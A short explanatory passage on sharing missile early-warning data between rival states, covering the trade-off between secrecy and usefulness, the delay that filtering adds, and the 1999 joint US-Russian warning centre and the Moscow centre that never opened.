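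The main drawback of sharing warning data is the loss of secrecy, because raw data would show how faint a target the sensors can detect and where they have gaps. Governments could share only the time, launch area and heading of each missile, which would hide much of this but also remove the details the other side needs to judge an ambiguous track. Filtering the data also takes time. If it delayed each report by two minutes, the other side could still use the report during a 32-minute flight but would hardly have time to during an eight-minute one.

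The United States and Russia have jointly monitored missile warning data once, at the end of 1999, when Russian officers joined Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado in case the date change to 2000 caused computer faults. The next year the two presidents agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow. It never opened, because the governments argued over taxes and liability and then relations worsened.
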